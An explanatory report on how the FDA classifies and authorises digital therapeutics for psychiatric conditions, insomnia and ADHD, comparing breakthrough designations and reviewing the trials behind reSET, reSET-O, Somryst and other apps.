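# Breakthrough designation and the regulation of digital therapeutics in psychiatry and neurodevelopment

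## What is a digital therapeutic, and when do regulators treat it as a medical device?

A digital therapeutic is software that itself delivers a treatment for a diagnosed condition. A typical example is Somryst, an app for chronic insomnia. *Digital Mental Health* (Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues, 2026), a review of authorised products, describes it as a nine-week course built on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment aimed at the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. A therapist could teach much the same course in person. EndeavorRx, by contrast, is a video game that clinicians prescribe to children and teenagers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and playing it is the treatment. The term does not cover apps that support care without delivering treatment, such as those that connect a patient to a therapist by video or store a mood diary.

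In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates digital therapeutics as medical devices, even though they have no physical parts, because section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device broadly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for the agency's outside advisers, includes the definition. A device is an instrument, machine or "other similar or related article" that is recognised in an official drug compendium, is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or is intended to affect the structure or a function of the body. It must also achieve its main purpose without chemical action in or on the body and without being metabolised, which separates a device from a drug.

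An app sold to treat depression easily fits this definition. Because it is a device, software on its own cannot receive Breakthrough Therapy designation, which is for drugs and biologics. Its makers apply to the Breakthrough Devices Program instead.

### Intended use

Whether an app is a device depends on its intended use, meaning the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA infers that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the way the company distributes it. A breathing exercise sold to help people unwind after work is probably not a device, but the same exercise, with the same code, is a device if the company sells it as a treatment for generalised anxiety disorder. The FDA cannot, however, infer a new intended use solely from a firm's knowledge that clinicians prescribe its authorised device for another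 condition.

Indications for use are narrower and name the specific patients and conditions that the product is for. For example, the indication for Rejoyn, a depression app, covers symptoms of major depressive disorder in people who already take antidepressants, according to *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by Scott (2025), an official on the FDA's psychiatry devices team.

In practice, intended use and risk together sort mental health software into three groups.

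**Software that is not a device.** The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the device definition to exclude software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided that this purpose is unrelated to a disease or condition. The developers of most mental health apps claim this exclusion. The FDA cites an estimate that there are tens of thousands of apps for monitoring and supporting mental health, and it has not reviewed most of those on sale.

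**Devices under enforcement discretion.** Some software meets the legal definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements because it considers the risk low. The agency's standard example is a "skill of the day" program, which offers a behavioural technique or an audio message to people with diagnosed conditions such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when their anxiety rises. The FDA's list of such software also includes reminders for people recovering from addiction, and location alerts that warn them when they come near a place already marked as high-risk. The FDA sets out the general policy in its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). According to the agency's online guide to that policy, software that helps users manage their own condition can qualify if it does so "without providing specific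 treatment or treatment suggestions".

That line is hard to draw consistently. A coping technique in a "skill of the day" tool may come from the same CBT manual as a lesson in an authorised app. The two then differ mainly in whether the maker claims to help patients maintain skills they already have or to treat the disorder. The policy is also provisional, since the FDA describes only what it intends to enforce "at this time". The agency has not checked whether any product in this group works.

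The FDA concentrates on software that could endanger a patient if it failed to work as intended. The danger from an app for depression or addiction is seldom physical. The first risk Scott lists for computerised behavioural therapy is ineffective treatment that leads to a worsening condition, followed by software failure that delays access and then mistakes in use. The agency therefore treats an ineffective app as a hazard in itself, which is the main reason it wants clinical data. The list of risks for ADHD games is longer and includes frustration, nausea, headache, eye strain, seizures, screen addiction and poorer sleep.

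The FDA once drew the boundary elsewhere. Its 1987 draft policy exempted several kinds of software from registration and premarket notification, including programs that left room for "competent human intervention", according to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023). (Pear Therapeutics, which developed Somryst, funded that article and employed three of its four authors.) This criterion suited software whose output a professional could check before acting on it, but it offers little help with an app that a patient uses alone at home.

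### Classes and controls

The FDA places every device in one of three classes, based on how much regulation the device needs for what the statute calls reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

General controls apply to all three classes of device unless a regulation grants an exemption. These controls require manufacturers to register their establishments, list their devices, follow quality rules in production and report adverse events. If general controls are enough by themselves, the device belongs in class I, as a manual toothbrush does.

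A device belongs in class II when general controls are insufficient but the FDA knows enough to write special controls for that type of device. These may include performance standards, patient registries, specific labelling, or data that the maker must supply before sale. Psychiatric digital therapeutics are in this class, under one regulation for computerised behavioural therapy and another for ADHD software. For behavioural therapy, the special controls are clinical performance data, labelling, and software checks (verification, validation and hazard analysis).

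Class III covers devices that support or sustain life, are important in preventing impairment of health, or may present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, when the controls used for lower classes are not enough or there is too little information to tell. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains that federal law also automatically puts a device in class III if it does not belong to a type already on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. A new type of app therefore formally starts in the same class as life-supporting implants, even if it looks harmless.

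The risk labels for these classes are imprecise. *Regulatory Controls* describes class II as moderate to high risk, while the 2025 briefing refers to low- to moderate-risk devices when describing the routes to class II. According to the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the legal test is whether the available controls are sufficient.

### Three routes to sale

To get *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the statute, an applicant must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The FDA takes this to mean that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, judged on intended use, technology and, where needed, performance tests. A device does not qualify if it has no predicate, if it has a new intended use, or if its technology differs from the predicate's in ways that raise different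 questions of safety and effectiveness.

*De Novo classification* allows a new device of low to moderate risk to move out of automatic class III. A company can apply after a failed 510(k), or directly if it concludes that no predicate exists. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the applicant must show that general controls, with or without special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. An applicant that wants class II also proposes the special controls. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, excluding time spent waiting for further information. If it grants the request, the company may sell the product, the FDA writes a new classification regulation, and later applicants can use the product as a predicate. If it declines, the device stays in class III and the company may not sell it,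 but can gather more data and try again, or apply for premarket approval.

*Premarket approval* is the route for class III devices, and the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes it as the most stringent type of application. The applicant must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, without relying on its similarity to another device. All the products that Albitar and colleagues reviewed went through 510(k) or De Novo instead.

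The correct term for an FDA decision depends on the regulatory route. The FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves a premarket approval application, so a headline about an "FDA-approved" therapy app is almost always wrong. The general term for all three decisions is "authorised".

Albitar and colleagues warn that a 510(k) does not necessarily require direct evidence of clinical effectiveness, and they advise clinicians to read authorisation only as permission to market. Watson and colleagues, however, describe the 510(k) route for digital treatments as one that does require clinical data. The warning is right about 510(k) devices in general, but psychiatric software is a partial exception because the special controls for its device types call for clinical data, and later products must meet them too. Lakhan (2026), in *Version-to-Evidence Traceability in Prescription Digital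 Therapeutics*, audited the public FDA files of 15 prescription products and found an identifiable clinical study behind every one, either in the product's own file or in that of an earlier version. This does not show how good the studies were, and Albitar and colleagues found that the strength of the evidence varied greatly between products.

### Prescription and over-the-counter products

Most authorised digital mental health devices are available only on prescription. The FDA's *Prescription devices* (2024), a section of the federal regulations, covers any device that is safe only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner because of its potential for harm, how it is used or the other measures its use requires. Nobody could write adequate directions for a layperson to use such a device alone, so the rule exempts the maker from providing them, provided that the label carries "Rx only"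 or an equivalent warning and the company sells the device only to a practitioner or on a practitioner's order.

Under the rule, a practitioner can be a physician, dentist, veterinarian or anyone else whom state law licenses to use or order the device, and an "other order" can take the place of a prescription. The law firm Epstein Becker Green argues that much of the industry has read this too narrowly by carrying over habits from pharmaceuticals, where only professionals with prescribing powers can start a treatment. The rule's wording supports the firm's reading. But licensing depends on state law, so a psychologist or counsellor might be able to order a therapy app in one state and not in another.

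An over-the-counter device does not need a prescription. Its maker has to show the FDA that consumers can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber, and the agency may require tests with ordinary users or special instructions for getting started. A company that wants to sell a cleared prescription device over the counter will probably need a new submission, since directions written for a clinician may not be enough for a patient. EndeavorOTC, a version of the EndeavorRx game for adults, has over-the-counter clearance. It may appear in the same app store as wellness apps that the FDA has not reviewed.

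### Terms used in trials

Randomisation means that chance alone decides which participants receive the treatment and which receive the comparison. A digital control is a sham app that resembles the treatment app but lacks the part thought to work. The primary endpoint is the main outcome, chosen before the trial begins, on which the investigators will judge success. Effect size, usually given as Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores:

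d = (average in treatment group − average in control group) / standard deviation

If patients using a treatment app improve by 9 points on a depression scale and patients using a sham improve by 6, the difference is 3 points. With a standard deviation of 10, the effect size d is 0.3. Readers can use d to compare trials that used different scales, but it doesn't measure whether a 3-point difference matters to a patient.

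Sham apps matter because people in behavioural health trials often improve on a placebo. The FDA expects the control to match the treatment app in everything except the specific therapeutic element, including the time participants spend on it.

### How many products have authorisation

In November 2025 the FDA said it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, including diagnostic aids. Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gives four examples of these aids: TOVA and QbCheck, which are computerised attention tests used in assessing ADHD, and Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, which help clinicians diagnose autism.

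Albitar and colleagues searched the FDA's databases up to 14 May 2026 and found 16 products that patients use on prescription or under a clinician's direction. Twelve support treatment and four support diagnosis. Three of the twelve (Freespira, NightWare and Prism) rely on wearables, biofeedback or physiological monitoring. The review left out EndeavorOTC because consumers can buy it without a prescription. Since that search, the FDA has cleared Motivista, the first authorised treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation (Kuntz, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, October 2026). Adding EndeavorOTC and Motivista brings the total to at least 18.

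Eleven of the 18 are treatments that run on an ordinary phone, tablet or computer. The dates for the prescription products come from *Timing of Manufacturer Announcements After Regulatory Authorization of Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2026).

| Product | Condition | Route | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | Substance use disorder | De Novo | September 2017 |
| reSET-O | Opioid use disorder, alongside buprenorphine | 510(k) | December 2018 |
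| Somryst | Chronic insomnia | 510(k) | March 2020 |
| EndeavorRx | ADHD, now ages 8 to 17 | De Novo | June 2020 |
| Rejoyn | Major depressive disorder, alongside antidepressants | 510(k) | March 2024 |
| MamaLift Plus | Postpartum depression | 510(k) | April 2024 |
| SleepioRx | Insomnia | 510(k) | August 2024 |
| DaylightRx | Generalised anxiety disorder | 510(k) | August 2024 |
| EndeavorOTC (over the counter) | ADHD in adults | 510(k) | 2024 |
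| Prismira, now LumosityRx | ADHD in adults aged 22 to 55 | 510(k) | June 2025 |
| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 510(k) | July 2026 |

Only reSET and EndeavorRx needed a De Novo request. The other nine reached the market by comparison with a predicate.

The total depends on how products are defined and counted. Albitar and colleagues merged 26 FDA records into their 16 products, so a count of authorisations would be higher. The FDA published no list of products with its own figure, and its account of the conditions covered includes eating disorders, irritable bowel syndrome and fibromyalgia, which none of the 16 products address.

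## Which breakthrough designation applies to software, and what does it change?

Breakthrough Device designation is the only breakthrough designation open to a treatment app. It gives the app's maker closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but not permission to sell the app. In psychiatry, it is easy to confuse with Breakthrough Therapy designation because companies announce both. Kuntz (2026), in *September 2026 in Review*, reports that the FDA gave Breakthrough Therapy designation to DT120, a tablet of lysergide (LSD) for major depressive disorder. The maker of an app for the same disorder would have to apply under a different section of the law, and the app would have to pass a different test.

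### Two programmes with similar names

The drug programme is based on section 506 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (titled *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* in the U.S. Code), and the device programme is based on section 515B (*Breakthrough devices*).

| | Breakthrough Therapy | Breakthrough Device |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Drugs and biologics (medicines derived from living sources, such as vaccines) | Devices, including software |
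| Condition | Serious or life-threatening | Life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating |
| Test | The product may improve substantially on existing therapies on a clinically significant endpoint | The product provides more effective treatment or diagnosis, and meets one of four further grounds |
| Evidence needed to enter | Preliminary clinical evidence | Literature, or preliminary bench, animal or clinical data |
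| When the maker can apply | With the application to begin human trials, or later | Any time before the application to sell |
| Time limit for the FDA's decision | 60 days | 60 days |
| Main benefits | Meetings, early advice, senior reviewers, help with efficient trial design | Early advice, senior oversight, agreed data plans and trial protocols, priority review |
| Standard for permission to sell | Unchanged | Unchanged |

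The designations differ most in the evidence they require. A drug company must already have results from patients. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Therapy*, those results should generally show a clear advantage over available therapy, and the agency considers both the size of the effect and the importance of the outcome.

A device company can qualify with less evidence. The FDA's guidance on the criteria, *Breakthrough Devices Program* (2023), gives the example of a company that combines laboratory tests of its device with published literature on the principle behind it. A therapy app could in theory qualify with software tests and published trials of CBT delivered by therapists, without any trial of the app itself.

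The FDA may turn down a request for a device with a suitable design if the request lacks data on what the device can do, although testing need not be finished, according to the National Institutes of Health's advice for applicants, *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023). In this respect the device programme is closer to fast track, a separate designation for drugs. Nonclinical data can be enough for fast track, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions Breakthrough Therapies*.

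### How a psychiatric app can qualify

Every applicant must show that its device could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The FDA defines "irreversibly debilitating" more broadly than its examples (cancer, stroke, severe heart attacks and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) suggest, which matters for ADHD and depression because the phrase seems a poor fit for them. The agency looks for a substantial effect on day-to-day functioning and accepts that persistent or recurrent conditions can sometimes count as irreversible. Short-lived problems that clear up by themselves usually do not qualify.

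"More effective" means more effective than the current standard of care in the United States. A device can meet this criterion without having a stronger effect in the same patient, because the FDA also considers whether it could reach people who have few or no other options. For example, patients may be able to use it in more settings and so be more likely to keep to their treatment. This helps the makers of therapy apps, who often argue that there are too few therapists. The FDA says that considering access does not change what a company must prove before it can sell a device.

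The device must then meet at least one of four further grounds:

- It represents a breakthrough technology, which can be a new application of an existing one.
- No approved or cleared alternative exists. Drugs count as alternatives, provided that they are part of current care for the same indication.
- It offers significant advantages over the alternatives, such as helping patients to manage their own care.
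- Its availability is in the best interest of patients, for instance those who cannot tolerate the available treatment or have not responded to it.

An ADHD app would have difficulty qualifying on the second ground because approved medicines are already standard treatment. An app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia had a much better case, since no authorised treatment existed until Motivista. Addiction apps have another possible route, because under a later law, the SUPPORT Act, the programme may cover certain non-addictive products that treat pain or addiction.

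### Reasonable expectation and reasonable assurance

When deciding on breakthrough designation, the FDA asks whether there is a reasonable expectation that the device could work as intended and that, if it did, it could help patients more than current care. The FDA applies a higher standard for authorisation, requiring reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for De Novo classification or premarket approval, or substantial equivalence for a 510(k).

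An expectation that a product will work, which can be enough for breakthrough designation, may fall far short of assurance that it does. Suppose a first trial of an app for depression has 20 patients in the app group and 20 in the sham group, and finds an effect size of 0.5. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the result is compatible with both no benefit and a very large one. The FDA might reasonably consider this promising enough for designation. A later trial with several hundred patients could then find an effect near zero, showing that the designated app does not work.

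Designation does not prove that a product is safe or effective, and Congress did not intend it to. Section 515B does not change the criteria for any of the three routes to sale, and section 506 has a matching clause for drugs.

Congress let companies postpone some evidence until after a device is on sale, but only for premarket approval applications. For those devices, the FDA may accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks if earlier access is valuable enough and the company will collect adequate data later. The agency weighs the gain from earlier access against the harm to patients if the later data showed that the device was ineffective or unsafe. The FDA may also postpone some factory inspections for up to 12 months after approval.

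This concession matters little for psychiatric apps, which have so far reached the market through 510(k) clearance or De Novo classification. Their makers cannot use a designation to replace a premarket trial with a promise to collect data after sale.

### What a designated company gets

The main benefit is early agreement with the FDA about evidence. In a "sprint" discussion, the company and the agency try to settle one topic within a fixed period, such as 45 days. The maker of a depression app could use a sprint to choose the primary endpoint or decide what the sham app should contain. The FDA intends to stand by its feedback unless an important new safety or effectiveness issue emerges. The company can also ask the FDA to agree to a data development plan, which sets out the evidence the company will collect.

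A clinical protocol agreement goes further, because it binds both the FDA and the company in writing. It can change only if both agree in writing, or if the director of the reviewing office finds a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness. In the second case, the director must first offer the company a meeting. For a therapy app, such an agreement may be more useful than a faster review, since a company cannot fix a completed trial if the FDA rejects its sham control.

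Under priority review, the FDA puts a submission at the top of the queue and adds reviewers if necessary. This does not guarantee a quick decision. In the agency's experience, breakthrough devices may take longer to review because they raise new scientific issues. It expects patients to get devices sooner mainly because of the earlier discussions.

The designation has drawbacks too. *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that more FDA involvement can lead to stricter demands for evidence and more complex trials, which smaller companies may find hard to afford. Obtaining the designation also takes time and money.

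Designation can also help somewhat in seeking payment. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, provides national coverage for up to five breakthrough devices a year, according to MedTech Dive. The device industry wants that coverage extended to all breakthrough devices.

### How many devices have it

By 30 June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,320 breakthrough designations and 210 marketing authorisations for designated devices, according to its web page *Breakthrough Devices Program*. New designations peaked at 206 in 2021 and have been fairly steady since, with 166 in 2022, 145 in 2023, 165 in 2024 and 164 in the financial year 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

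Although 210 is 16% of 1,320, this is not a success rate, because many of the devices are still in development. Some products also appear on the FDA's list more than once because they have received several authorisations, and the list omits any device that the FDA authorised for an indication other than the one it had designated.

Psychiatric software is a very small part of the programme. By the end of June 2026, the FDA had authorised ten treatment apps for psychiatric conditions, insomnia or ADHD. Only one of them, reSET-O, is on the list; EndeavorRx, Somryst and Rejoyn are not. The list also includes NightWare, which treats nightmares, and the autism diagnostic aids EarliPoint and Canvas Dx (listed under its earlier name, Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid). Most authorised treatment apps therefore reached the market without a breakthrough designation for their authorised use.

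### How well tested breakthrough devices are

Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis by Kadakia and colleagues of 75 breakthrough treatment devices that the FDA authorised between January 2016 and September 2024. Eight of the devices had no clinical testing before sale. The other 67 had 75 pivotal studies (the main studies behind the applications), of which 39 were randomised. About half of the 81 primary endpoints were surrogates, measurements that stand in for an outcome patients would notice. About one device in seven received authorisation despite missing its primary endpoint for effectiveness.

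The FDA required post-market studies for only 30 of the 75 devices. Kadakia and colleagues propose that Congress let the agency withdraw a device's designation when such studies fail to confirm a benefit. They note that the FDA already has this authority for drugs in its expedited programmes, and has withdrawn about 15% of breakthrough drug designations.

These results are a good reason not to treat designation as a mark of quality, but they provide little evidence about therapy apps, because about 70% of the sample was devices for heart, bone and nerve conditions. The special controls for psychiatric apps also require clinical data, so these apps should not be among the devices with no clinical testing.

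Recalls are weaker evidence because they can have many causes, some of them easy to correct. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) counts 17 recalled devices among the 160 authorised by mid-2025, only one of them in the most serious recall class.

### reSET-O: a breakthrough with a predicate

reSET-O, the app for opioid use disorder, entered through the Expedited Access Pathway. The FDA launched that programme in 2015, and the Breakthrough Devices Program later replaced it. Because the two had similar aims and criteria, the FDA now counts the older designations as breakthrough designations.

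The app, reSET-O, also followed the 510(k) route, so its maker, Pear Therapeutics, had to argue that it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That seems to contradict its breakthrough designation. Medtech Insight's *Opioid Use Disorder App Marks A Path For 510(k) 'Breakthrough' Devices* describes it as among the first products to combine the two.

The combination has since become common. More than half of the breakthrough devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 went through 510(k), which Stanford Law School calls surprising. This is probably because the two tests use different comparisons. The FDA compares a device with an earlier device for a 510(k), but with the care that patients currently receive for a designation. Only one of the four further grounds for designation requires new technology, so an app can resemble an older app and still offer something better than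 standard treatment. Outsiders can seldom check this reasoning in a particular case because the FDA rarely reports which ground it relied on.

reSET-O also shows that priority review can be slow. Its file number, K173681, belongs to a submission made in 2017, and the FDA cleared the app on 10 December 2018. At least eleven months passed between the two, although that includes any time the agency spent waiting for Pear.

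### NightWare and Motivista

The FDA granted NightWare's De Novo request on 6 November 2020. NightWare is a kit built around a smartwatch, which detects signs of a nightmare during sleep and vibrates to interrupt it. De Novo fits more naturally with the idea of a breakthrough because it is for devices without a predicate. NightWare is also further from ordinary talking therapy than the other psychiatric products in the programme, because its treatment is a vibration during sleep.

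Motivista followed the usual order, receiving breakthrough designation before anyone could know whether it worked and FDA clearance only after its trial. Psychiatric Times' *Prescription Digital Therapeutic for Schizophrenia Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reported the designation while the app was still in CONVOKE, a 16-week randomised trial that Click Therapeutics and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim had started in 2023.

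According to Kuntz, the designation covered adults and older adolescents, but the clearance is only for people aged 18 and over. A company's product may therefore be cleared for a narrower group of patients than the company first announced.

### Wysa and Woebot

Wysa is a conversational agent, a smartphone program that supports users through text conversation. Its designation covers a specific group of patients. Open Minds' *Wysa Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation For AI-Led Mental Health Conversational Agent* describes them as adults with depression and anxiety who have also been diagnosed with chronic musculoskeletal pain, which is pain lasting more than three months. The program delivers CBT to reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, limit pain's interference with daily life and improve physical function.

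BioWorld's shorter report lists the conditions as "chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety", which readers could easily take to mean three separate groups of patients. The difference matters because the FDA designates a device for a particular indication. Wysa's designation does not cover someone who uses a chatbot for depression alone, and it is not evidence about the company's other products. Wysa was not on the FDA's list of authorised breakthrough devices at the end of June 2026.

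Woebot, another therapy chatbot, is not on that list either. The list covers only designated devices that later received authorisation, so the FDA may still have designated it. A claim that Woebot received a designation in a given year needs a company announcement to support it.

### Cenextra

Cenextra is a series of arcade-style video games for children with ADHD. The games are meant to strengthen executive functioning, the mental processes people use to plan, organise and control their behaviour. Florida State University (2026), whose psychologists developed the games, announced their breakthrough designation on 13 July. The university says the FDA based the decision on its evaluation of two controlled trials at the university's Children's Learning Clinic. The National Institutes of Health supported those trials with $3 million, and more trials are under way with another $9 million. Sky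 Therapeutics, the start-up that licensed the games, cannot yet market them as a treatment for ADHD.

The university's announcement does not identify the two trials or give their results. One of them is probably the trial reported in *Does central executive training and/or inhibitory control training improve emotion regulation*, which tested similar training in children with ADHD. The investigators randomly assigned children to central executive training, which exercises working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it), or inhibitory control training, which exercises the ability to hold back a response.

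The 94 children were referred between March 2017 and April 2021. The investigators tested them before, during and after treatment, and again two to four months later. Earlier analyses had found that central executive training improved other areas of behaviour and functioning more than inhibitory control training did, so the investigators expected the same for emotion regulation, a secondary outcome.

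Because both groups received training, a difference between them is unlikely to come only from the attention the children received or from their families' hopes. But if both groups improve by similar amounts, the trial cannot show whether either programme is better than no training.

It is also uncertain how well the clinic's results will carry over to a product for sale. Before the pandemic, the children made three visits of about three and a half hours each for the initial evaluation alone. The university is still turning its academic prototype into a version for families who live too far from Tallahassee to visit the clinic. Children who play at home will have less contact with staff and may practise less, so the home version will need its own evidence.

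### Publicity and secrecy

Until the FDA authorises a device, it generally cannot disclose whether a company has requested designation or what the agency decided, unless the company has made this public. The public record is one-sided because companies have good reason to announce a designation, which may interest investors and clinicians, but little reason to announce a refusal. The FDA can also withdraw a designation if the device no longer meets the criteria or the request contained false information, but the public may never learn of it.

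Stanford Law School reports that the FDA began publishing its list of authorised breakthrough devices only in 2022, after journalists questioned the agency's lack of transparency.

Florida State University's announcement correctly explains that designation is not the same as approval or clearance, but it makes two claims that are hard to verify. One is that Cenextra is the first ADHD treatment to receive the designation. The FDA's list contains no ADHD treatment, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because another company could have a designated ADHD product that is still in development and has never been announced.

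The university also states, without giving a source, that the FDA denies most applications. The FDA publishes the number of designations it has granted but not the number of requests or refusals, so nobody can calculate a denial rate from its figures. For Breakthrough Therapy designation, the FDA's *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests Received by Fiscal Year* shows that the agency's centre for biologics received 27 requests in the 2025 financial year, granted 10 and denied 13. Those requests concerned biologics and faced a stricter test for early evidence, so they are not evidence of how often the FDA turns down an app.

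## How did therapy programs for addiction and insomnia open the route for later apps?

On 14 September 2017 the FDA granted Pear Therapeutics' De Novo request for reSET, a 12-week program for substance use disorder. The decision allowed Pear to sell the app and created a legal category, the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders", whose definition does not mention addiction. Companies have since used that category to bring apps for insomnia, depression and anxiety to market without filing their own De Novo requests.

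### The class that reSET created

The federal device regulations define the category at 21 CFR 882.5801. The FDA order that established it, *Classification of the Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device for Psychiatric Disorders* (2017), describes a prescription device that provides "a computerized version of condition-specific behavioral therapy" alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The therapy must be specific to a condition, but that can be any psychiatric condition. If the FDA had limited the definition to substance use disorder, the maker of an insomnia app would probably have needed to file a De Novo request.

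The order names three risks and the special controls that answer each.

| Risk | Special controls |
|---|---|
| The treatment is ineffective and the patient's condition worsens | Clinical data; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; labelling |
| The software fails and delays access to treatment | Software verification, validation and hazard analysis; labelling |
| The patient or clinician uses the device wrongly | Labelling |

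The clinical data must describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate that model "as implemented by the device". The software documents must show that the program delivers the therapy model effectively. The labelling must include illustrated instructions, a list of compatible phones or tablets, and warnings that the app is not a standalone therapy or a substitute for medication. Doctors must also receive a summary of the clinical testing.

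The new class was meant partly to spare later companies some work. Pear applied for reSET in May 2016 and waited 16 months for a decision. The 510(k) reviews that followed were only somewhat faster. According to the FDA database, reSET-O took just over a year and Somryst took about nine months.

### The reSET trial

reSET teaches the community reinforcement approach, a form of CBT that tries to make a life without drugs more rewarding. It has 61 short therapy lessons on subjects such as recognising triggers and refusing drugs. After most lessons the patient takes a quiz and must answer each question correctly three times. A clinician can follow the patient's progress, cravings and reported drug use on a dashboard.

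The evidence came from a trial by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which the FDA's decision summary describes (republished in full by Innolitics, a device software consultancy). The investigators randomly assigned 507 adults who had recently started outpatient treatment to two groups for 12 weeks. One group received their clinic's usual treatment, typically four to six hours of therapy a week. The other had two fewer hours of face-to-face therapy a week and used a desktop version of reSET, completing at least four modules a week. The trial was not blinded, so participants and staff knew who had the program.

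The two primary outcomes were abstinence in weeks 9 to 12 and time until the patient dropped out of treatment. The investigators judged abstinence from urine tests and patients' own reports, and a sign of drug use or heavy drinking in either counted against it.

| Outcome | Usual treatment | reSET and reduced treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinent, all 507 participants | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Abstinent, excluding people who mainly used opioids (399) | 17.6% | 40.3% |
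| Abstinent, people who mainly used opioids (108) | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Dropped out, all participants | 36.5% | 27.8% |
| Dropped out, excluding people who mainly used opioids | 36.8% | 23.8% |

The overall differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 for abstinence and 0.03 for dropout). The investigators attributed none of the adverse events to the program. However, people who mainly used opioids did worse with reSET than without it. That result comes from a small subgroup and barely reaches statistical significance, but it led the FDA to exclude these patients from the indication.

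The abstinence and retention outcomes also overlap. The analysis counted missing abstinence data as failures, so it treated patients who left treatment and stopped giving samples as not abstinent. Because fewer people left the reSET group, part of its higher abstinence rate may come from keeping people in contact with the clinic.

### What the rewards mean for the result

Only the reSET group could earn rewards for finishing modules and passing drug tests, a technique called contingency management. The rewards were vouchers for either a congratulatory message or a prize. Most prizes were worth about $1, some about $20, and a few $80 to $100.

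The trial therefore compared usual treatment with a package of lessons, rewards and fewer hours of therapy, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the lessons. The rewards alone could have produced much the same results by keeping people attending and abstinent.

The FDA handled this problem through the labelling. The indication describes reSET as an adjunct to a contingency management system, and the limitations note that nobody has evaluated its benefit without such incentives. This keeps clinical use closer to what the investigators tested. However, "adjunct" suggests that the lessons add something to the rewards, which only a trial with rewards in both groups could show. The app gives virtual feedback by default if the clinician chooses no other reward, so a patient at a clinic without a budget for prizes may receive a weaker incentive than the trial participants did.

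Extra contact with staff could also have helped the reSET group, since most of its members usually used the program at the clinic. The FDA looked separately at people who used it elsewhere and again found more abstinence than with usual treatment. This makes staff contact less likely to explain the whole difference. However, people were not randomly assigned to use the program in one place or another, so those who used it elsewhere may have differed in other ways.

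The investigators tested a desktop version, not the phone app that Pear later sold. The FDA compared the content of the two versions and concluded that the app would probably give a similar benefit. Whether any benefit lasts beyond 12 weeks is unknown.

### reSET-O and the change of outcome

Pear's next product, reSET-O, was for people with opioid use disorder, the group in which reSET had failed. reSET-O is used alongside buprenorphine, which reduces craving and withdrawal, whereas the reSET trial had excluded anyone on opioid replacement medication. Pear used reSET as the predicate for reSET-O.

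According to Pear's 510(k) summary, in the Innolitics database, the trial had 170 participants. All of them received buprenorphine, gave urine samples three times a week, saw a clinician every other week, and could earn rewards. One group also used the therapy program. Over 12 weeks, 17.6% of that group dropped out, compared with 31.6% of the other group (p = 0.02).

This trial isolates the effect of the lessons better than the reSET trial did because both groups had contingency management. But it had no sham program, so the extra attention could still explain some of the difference.

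The trial's primary outcome was the longest continuous period without opioids or cocaine, but Pear acknowledges in its summary that reSET-O has not been shown to improve abstinence by a clinically significant amount. The indication therefore covers only better retention in treatment. AccessGUDID's *reSET-O* entry, in the federal device registry, states more bluntly that the app "has not been shown to decrease illicit drug use". Retention still has some value. In the reSET decision, the FDA reasoned that patients who stay longer give clinicians more chances to treat their other conditions.

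Rewards may have produced most of the abstinence in the first trial, but the two trials don't establish this because they involved different drugs and different medical care. The second trial was also much smaller and could have missed a moderate effect.

### Somryst takes the class beyond addiction

Pear again used reSET as the predicate for Somryst, its insomnia app. The evidence came from two randomised trials of SHUTi, an equivalent browser-based program. The 510(k) summary, also in the Innolitics database, reports both trials. Their main measure was the Insomnia Severity Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, with higher scores meaning worse insomnia.

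The larger trial, GoodNight, enrolled 1,149 people in Australia to test whether treating insomnia could prevent depression. The control group used HealthWatch, an interactive website about general health that required similar effort but had no content on sleep or mental health. After nine weeks, insomnia scores had fallen by 8.6 points with SHUTi and 2.9 points with HealthWatch. In the SHUTi group, 63% of people responded to treatment, defined as a drop of more than 7 points, compared with 14% of the control group.

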